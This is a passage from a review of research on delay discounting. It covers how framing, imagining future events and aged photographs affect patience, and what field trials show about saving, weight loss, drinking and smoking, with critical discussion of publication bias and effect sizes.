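Counting statistically significant results gives a tiny effect the same weight as a huge one and records a near miss as a failure. For example, the one failure among the 11 experiments on connection to the future was Hershfield and colleagues' comparison of people who saw their own aged face with people who saw somebody else's. It had only 21 participants, and the result just missed significance (p = 0.056).

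Scholten and colleagues' count doesn't always reflect what an experiment was testing. They list two of Ebert and Prelec's experiments among the failures because patience didn't rise overall, but Ebert and Prelec had predicted a crossover and found it, with more patience about short delays and less about long ones.

Another weakness is that the 12 successes out of 12 for abstract thinking, concrete thinking and distance combine support for two predictions that seem to conflict. Seven of these experiments encouraged abstract thinking, while three made the later reward more concrete, for example by offering a trip to Paris instead of its value in money. One of the seven is also Kelley and Schmeichel's experiment on thoughts of death, which Tunney and Raybould failed to replicate.

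A near-perfect record may even be a warning sign. Researchers often plan studies to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At that rate, about 21 of 26 experiments would succeed on average, and 25 or more would succeed about 2% of the time. An experiment with 50 people in each group has about a 70% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5). In a set of 26 such experiments, 25 or more would succeed about 0.1% of the time.

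Selective publication could produce the same record. If researchers ran 40 experiments, 25 succeeded and 14 of the 15 failures went unpublished, readers would see 25 successes out of 26. The training studies support this suspicion. Most of them reported no benefit but were still published, perhaps because researchers are more reluctant to discard months of work than a failed questionnaire experiment.

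There are more innocent explanations. Several of the 26 experiments had more than 500 participants, and others tested each person with both wordings, so they had a better chance of detecting an effect. Which wording counts as the treatment is also partly a matter of definition. Scholten and colleagues treat the delay wording as the control and the speedup wording as the treatment. If people had been more patient with the delay wording, a reviewer could have swapped the labels and still counted a success.

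Most of the studies did not report effect sizes or the figures needed to calculate them, so Scholten and colleagues could not compare how large the methods' effects were. They also could not formally test for publication bias, which they attributed to the variety of the studies and the nature of their review. Imai, Rutter and Camerer ran such a test on the related research on present bias and found modest selective reporting in favour of present bias.

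Later studies failed to reproduce some of the effects counted as successes. Two experiments had found that gratitude makes people more patient, but Mascioli (2023) could not reproduce the effect in *Effects of Gratitude and Cognitive Load on Delay Discounting*. Two others had found that people become more patient when they feel powerful, for example after being assigned the role of manager. Zhang and Smith found no such effect in two close, preregistered replications.

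### Comparing the effects

The next table summarizes the evidence on nine influences. Team counts are minimums, and researchers who have published together on an effect count as one team. A blank means the answer has not been established.

| Influence | Typical size | Separate teams | Preregistered tests by other teams | Real payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss | d about 1.3 in the 61-country survey | 4 | 1 survey, found | Yes |
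| Delay or speedup | $100 in three months worth $76 or $87 today | 6 | 1 survey, found with a changed measure | Yes |
| Date or length of wait | d = 0.33 in one study of 31 people | 7 | | Yes, mixed results |
| Explicit zeros | 3% to 6% of variation in one study of 27 people | 2 | | Yes |
| Falling or rising amounts | d about 0.6 | 2 | | |
| Imagining future events | g between 0.30 and 0.45 | More than 10 | | Yes |
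| Abstract mindset | | 2 | | |
| Imagining a lost job | Discount rate 3.6 times as high | 2 | 1, found | No |
| Writing about death | Direction varies | 3 | 1, not found | |

The effect sizes are not directly comparable. The survey's figure for gains and losses compares different outcomes, while the figures for dates and zeros compare different descriptions of the same outcome. Imagining a job loss has a large effect, but it also gives people a reason to want money early.

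In Scholten and colleagues' review, giving people dates instead of delays made them more patient in 11 of 12 experiments. Eight of those 11 came from just two teams, LeBoeuf's and Read's, and one team's experiments can share the same flaw. The effect looks more secure now that other teams have found it, including the German group whose eye-movement and brain-scanning work Bröder and Krauß discuss. The twelfth experiment, by Karolina Lempert and colleagues, did not find the effect. It gave 60 people a chance of real payment and mixed dates and delays at random, which may have led people to treat the two alike.

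All six experiments on explicit zeros in the review succeeded, but the four articles reporting them came from a small group of researchers. The psychologist James Gross co-wrote three of the articles, and Warren Bickel co-wrote the fourth and one of Gross's three. Jenkins and Hsu's later work is therefore a more useful check than another experiment from the same group would be.

Tunney and Raybould reproduced one experiment on imagined futures, so the blank for preregistered tests doesn't mean that nobody has repeated the work. The blanks for the abstract mindset are more worrying, because all the experiments that Scholten and colleagues list used imaginary money and the wider research on construal level theory has held up poorly.

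### Stable people, changing answers

People who discount more steeply than others tend to do so again when researchers test them months later, so some psychologists regard the discount rate as a personality trait. People's answers also change with the wording of the question. These findings are compatible because stability usually refers to a person's rank within the group, while wording experiments measure the group's average.

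Suppose five people are choosing between $100 now and $150 in a year. The question first gives the wait as a length of time and then as a date. Giving the date lowers each person's discount rate by 36%, about the difference Keidel and colleagues found. The table uses the hyperbolic formula.

| Person | Rate with delay | Value today of $150 | Rate with date | Value today of $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
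| Ana | 0.20 | $125 | 0.128 | $133 |
| Ben | 0.40 | $107 | 0.256 | $119 |
| Chloe | 0.60 | $94 | 0.384 | $108 |
| Dev | 0.80 | $83 | 0.512 | $99 |
| Eva | 1.00 | $75 | 0.640 | $91 |

With the delay wording, only Ana and Ben wait for the $150. With the date, Chloe waits too, and Dev comes within a dollar of waiting. The average discount rate falls from 0.60 to 0.384, but Ana is still the most patient and Eva the least, and the correlation between the two sets of rates is 1. A researcher would miss the drop in rates by looking only at the correlation, and might conclude from the averages alone that patience is not a stable trait.

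Unlike these five, real people don't all respond in the same proportion, but their differences in patience are usually large compared with the effect of the wording. A shift of 0.33 standard deviations would make an average person more patient than about 63% of the original group, instead of 50%. After the same shift, someone who started one standard deviation less patient than average would still be well below the old average.

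The example also shows why impatient people can seem more sensitive to wording. Eva's and Ana's rates both fall by 36%, but Eva's falls by 0.36 and Ana's by only 0.072, so a researcher who compares the raw changes would find that Eva responded five times as strongly. Impatient people can also seem more sensitive if the researcher selects them for very high rates on a first test. Some of them will have scored high partly by chance, and their rates will tend to fall on the next test whatever the wording.

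Rewording a choice can affect a decision immediately without changing how patient someone usually is, but lasting change seems harder to achieve. In Scholten and colleagues' review, only five of the 19 training programmes clearly reduced discounting of money, compared with 86% of the experiments that briefly changed the task or the situation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most of the programmes treated people with addictions or other clinical problems, and many participants dropped out. Researchers also tested most of the brief changes immediately, before any effect had time to fade.

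## Field trials on saving and health

Field trials test whether messages or programmes change people's choices about their own money and health. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, as in a laboratory experiment, but then count their deposits or drinks, or measure their weight, often for months. Most trials on saving don't measure discount rates, so if someone saves more after an email, they may have become more patient, or the email may just have reminded them to save. Several health trials measure both discount rates and behaviour, and the two don't always change together.

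### Numbers in retirement-plan emails

*Small Cues Change Savings Choices* (Choi, Haisley and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial at a large technology company. Employees could pay part of each paycheck into a 401(k), a US retirement account, and the company also contributed. The researchers analysed emails to 4,723 employees in November 2009 and 3,487 in October 2010. Every email explained the company's contribution and how to save more. The researchers randomly assigned some employees to receive an email with an additional sentence or two containing a number.

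One version of the email suggested raising contributions by 1% of income and added that this was "just an example". Others suggested 3%, 10% or 20%, mentioned the plan's maximum of 60% of income, or gave an example of a yearly savings goal. The table shows how each group's contributions, as a share of income, differed from those of a control group whose email had no added number. The company pays bonuses in March, when many employees change their contributions.

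| Number in the email | Recipients | Until the bonus | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise by 1% | Higher savers, 2009 | −0.8 points | −0.8 points |
| Maximum of 60% | Lowest savers, 2009 | +1.8 points | +0.4 points |
| Raise by 3% | Higher savers, 2010 | −0.2 points | +1.1 points |
| Raise by 10% | Higher savers, 2010 | −0.2 points | +1.1 points |
| Raise by 20% | Higher savers, 2010 | −0.1 points | +1.0 points |
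| Goal of $7,000 | Middle savers, 2010 | 0.0 points | +0.3 points |
| Goal of $11,000 | Middle savers, 2010 | +1.1 points | −0.2 points |

Chance could easily explain the differences of 0.4 points or less, and the later figure for the 1% email is of borderline significance (p = 0.076). People who got the 1% email raised their contributions at first, but by less than the control group. For someone earning $100,000, the difference was about $700 over 11 months. Mentioning the 60% maximum had no overall effect on people who were already saving more.

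The results for the 3%, 10% and 20% emails are harder to interpret. They had no clear effect for almost five months, and then all three seemed to raise contributions by about the same amount. Choi and colleagues had expected anchors to work best immediately. They suggest that people may have reread the email later for its instructions. But they compared all three groups with the same control group of 560 people, so an unusual drop in that group's contributions would make all three emails look effective.

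With so many numbers and dates tested, some results could be flukes. A combined test of 30 effects gave a p value of 0.021, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them, but the test can't identify which ones are real. Choi and colleagues also describe a separate trial at the University of Minnesota, in which employees saw graphs of what they would gain by saving more. Six months later, those whose graphs used examples of up to $500 per pay period were contributing 0.2% more of their income than those whose examples went up to $250.

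As in the laboratory, people's answers moved towards the number they saw. Choi and colleagues accept that employees may have taken the number as advice despite the disclaimer. The trial therefore shows that a number can change how much people save, but not that their discount rates changed.

### Five dollars a day

*Temporal Reframing and Participation in a Savings Program* (Hershfield, Shu and Benartzi, 2019) reports a trial with Acorns, a US savings and investment app. In January 2017, the app invited 8,931 new users to set up regular deposits and randomly varied how it described the deposits. Three of the five offers came to about $150 a month and the other two to about $30.

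| Offer | People | Signed up | Still enrolled after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 a day | 1,772 | 30% | 19% |
| $35 a week | 1,826 | 10% | 7% |
| $150 a month | 1,744 | 7% | 5% |
| $7 a week | 1,817 | 40% | 31% |
| $30 a month | 1,772 | 22% | 17% |

Both percentages are shares of everyone who saw the offer. A quarter of those who signed up for $5 a day left within a month, compared with about 15% of those who signed up for the weekly or monthly version. But the daily offer still had almost four times as many savers as the monthly one after three months. Those savers' planned deposits came to roughly $2,850 a month for every 100 people who saw the daily offer, and $750 for every 100 who saw the monthly one.

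The daily offer also removed the gap in sign-ups between richer and poorer users. At $5 a day, 31% of people earning under $25,000 a year signed up, as did 30% of those earning $100,000 or more, compared with 5% and 15% at $150 a month.

Hershfield and colleagues suggest that giving up $5 hurts less than giving up $150, or that $5 makes people think of a coffee rather than an expensive dinner. People may also not have worked out what $5 a day adds up to, which would explain why more of them soon left. But the app took the money on the schedule it described, so the offers differed in more than wording. Someone with $60 in the bank can pay $5 today but not $150. A trial could separate the effect of the wording from that of the schedule by describing a deposit as "$5 a day" but collecting it once a month.

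The trial included only people who had just made a first deposit, about 45% of new users, so sign-up rates would probably be lower among people less interested in saving. The researchers also couldn't see users' other accounts, so some people may have saved money that would have been better used to pay off expensive debts.

Changing the description of a future date can also help. In *Using fresh starts to nudge increased retirement savings*, 6,082 university employees received letters offering them the choice to save more now or from a later date. They were more likely to choose the later date when the letter linked it to a new beginning, such as their birthday or the first day of spring, and were no less likely to start at once.

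### Aged photographs in Mexico

In a laboratory study, students who saw their own aged faces put more imaginary money into a retirement fund. In *Saving for retirement*, Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with 48,853 people in Mexico who had a retirement account and a mobile app for adding to it. Two of the researchers had also worked on the laboratory study.

In August 2018, half of the account holders received eight messages inviting them to meet their future self. Anyone who followed the link could take a selfie and see it aged by about 20 years. Below the picture, they were asked how much they wanted to save so that their older self would live well. The other half received ordinary reminders to save, with a direct link to the app.

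Only 28% of the first group took a selfie. Over the month, 412 people in that group (1.7%) made a one-off contribution, compared with 355 (1.5%) in the control group, or about one extra contributor for every 430 people invited. The messages had no significant effect on either of the two main outcomes Robalino and colleagues had registered before the trial, which were signing up for regular deposits and making a voluntary contribution of any kind. The researchers added the analysis of one-off contributions later, so its positive result (p < 0.05) is weaker evidence than it would be if they had registered that analysis in advance.

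The invited group contributed 54% more money in total, or about 24 pesos ($1.20) more per person. Because so few people contributed, a handful of large deposits could account for much of this difference, and Robalino and colleagues advise caution about it. Their estimate that a national campaign would bring in about 470 pesos for every peso spent depends on the same difference. They also assumed that the campaign would not use text messages, although texts produced 40% of first visits to the photo page in the trial.

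If the campaign did raise saving, the aged face may not have been the reason. The invitations were more intriguing than the control messages, and the question under the picture asked people to care for somebody. Robalino and colleagues acknowledge that people may just have paid more attention to saving. A better control group would also take selfies, but see their present faces above the same question.

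A smaller trial, *Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings*, came closer to isolating the effect of the picture. It randomly assigned 415 customers of an investment firm to a message that didn't mention the future self, a text about the future self, or the same text with an aged photograph. Making the future self more vivid increased customers' intentions to save for retirement, which are weaker evidence than actual deposits.

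The wording of a message may matter less than who sends it. *Can Making Family Salient Improve Retirement Contributions* describes trials in which customers of two Mexican pension firms received either their usual statement or one of four new versions. Three of these emphasised the gains from saving, the losses from not saving, or the customer's family, and the fourth included a reminder card to cut out. All four increased contributions at the firm that was performing well. At the other firm, customers didn't respond or became less likely to contribute. Since even the card increased contributions at the first firm, the new statements may have helped mainly by catching people's attention.

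### Imagined futures, weight and blood sugar

Health researchers have mostly tested episodic future thinking. *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice* (Colton, Connors and colleagues, 2024) pooled 12 studies of 951 adults with overweight or obesity. Imagining the future reduced discounting by 0.55 standard deviations and improved food choices by 0.31. Imagining more distant events was associated with larger improvements in food choices.

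Individual studies of eating have had mixed results. In one described by Brown and Stein, women with overweight or obesity recorded their imagined events, listened to them the next day over dinner in a food court, and ate fewer calories and less fat. In another, mothers who imagined future events three times bought groceries with fewer calories and less fat and salt. But in a later study by some of the same researchers, a week of daily practice didn't significantly change what mothers bought, although those who practised reported following a healthier diet.

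*Does episodic future thinking repair immediacy bias at home* (2020) studied people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is above normal but below the level for diabetes. Imagining the future made them more patient about money in the laboratory and at home. It didn't change how much food they said they would buy, or how much they ate when food was unlimited.

*Effects of 6-month episodic future thinking training on delay discounting, weight loss* (Epstein, Paluch and colleagues, 2022) tested whether months of practice at imagining future events would have a larger effect. All participants joined a six-month weight-loss programme with group meetings, a calorie limit and exercise goals. After six weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 64 people with prediabetes to one of two additions. One group wrote descriptions of seven future events, from one month to ten years away, and a phone app prompted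 them to picture these events, at first three times a day and later once a day. The control group was prompted equally often to report recent decisions about their health.

The imagining group became more patient about money than the control group, both when the events were on screen (p = 0.0035) and when they weren't (p = 0.048). Both groups lost weight, became more active and lowered their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months. By the end, 68% of participants had blood sugar below the prediabetes range. But the groups did not differ significantly on any of these health measures.

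Without the control group, readers could easily have credited the imagined futures with the improvement. *A Pilot Goal-Oriented Episodic Future Thinking Weight Loss Intervention* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) has this problem, because it combined future thinking with online lessons and coaching for 15 mothers and had no control group.

The six-month trial could have missed a weight-loss benefit from imagining the future. With about 32 people in each group, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. The shared programme may also have left little room for further improvement.

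### Alcohol and smoking

In *Episodic Future Thinking as an Intervention for Alcohol Use Disorder*, Fontes, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) recruited 64 heavy drinkers in Virginia who wanted to drink less but had no immediate plans for treatment. The researchers assigned 34 of them to imagine positive future events and 30 to recall events from the past two days. For four weeks, participants received two texts a day reminding them of the events they had imagined or recalled, and each morning they reported how much they had drunk the day before.

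The 52 people who completed the study answered questions about money on five occasions. The future group discounted less than the control group on the two occasions when their events appeared above the choices. The difference disappeared when the events were not shown, both at the end of the four weeks and a month later.

Participants had about five and a half drinks a day before the trial. The future group drank less in the first part of the four weeks and even less in the second. The control group also cut down at first, but then returned to its starting level. Because the trends in the two groups differed significantly, Fontes and colleagues conclude that imagining the future reduced drinking. However, the groups' average drinking didn't differ significantly at any stage. The statistical model also accounted for differences between people in how much they drank, but not in how much their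 drinking changed, which can make a difference between trends look more certain than it is.

The evidence on smoking comes mostly from short experiments. In one that Brown and Stein describe, smokers who imagined future events earned fewer puffs of a cigarette in a laboratory task. In another, imagining the future didn't change how many cigarettes smokers said they would buy, but it didn't make them more patient either. Neither result shows whether imagining the future helps people quit.

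### Why patience about money may not change behaviour

The effect may fade or depend on the reminder. In the alcohol trial, people were more patient only when they could see their events. The six-month trial found an effect without reminders, perhaps because people had practised for longer, but the p value was 0.048, so the result needs repeating. The women in the food court heard their recordings while they ate, whereas the drinkers got their texts at 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., possibly hours before their first drink. In *Connecting people with their future self improves health beliefs, intentions and behaviour*, visitors to a Dutch music festival who did a short exercise about their future self chose healthier snacks, but nobody has tested whether such a choice lasts beyond the day.

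Fading is a less likely explanation for the 2020 prediabetes study, because imagining the future changed the same people's choices about money but not about food. Someone can decide to wait for $100 without being any less hungry. The fall in drinking, if it was real, happened without a lasting change in discounting, so the imagined events may have worked in some other way, such as by reminding people that they wanted to cut down.

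Even a lasting change in discounting might have little effect on health. Hardisty and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.18 between discount rates and everyday behaviours. If that correlation is entirely due to discounting's effect on behaviour, reducing discounting by 0.55 standard deviations, the average in Colton and colleagues' review, would change behaviour by only about 0.10 standard deviations. A trial would need about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting this change, and the prediabetes and alcohol trials had 64 each. Imprecise questionnaires weaken correlations, so the true effect could be somewhat larger. But the review's figure for food choice is three times as large as the predicted change, which suggests either that imagined futures also affect eating in other ways or that small studies have exaggerated the benefit.

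A person who sets up a regular deposit keeps saving until they cancel it, while losing weight takes new decisions every day, many of them made when the person is hungry. A message that works for only a minute can therefore have a lasting effect on savings if it leads someone to sign up. This may be why the daily-deposit offer still made a large difference after three months, even though a quarter of those who accepted it dropped out in the first month.

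Most of these trials tested several techniques together. The future-thinking group in the six-month trial also learned to plan for upcoming temptations, while the control group reviewed past ones, so planning could have produced any benefit. Mücke, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Episodic Future Thinking for Cannabis Use Reduction*, plan two experiments that vary parts of the method separately. One will compare ways of delivering the method, and the other will test whether the imagined events need to be relevant to cannabis. Both will measure cannabis use as well as discounting.
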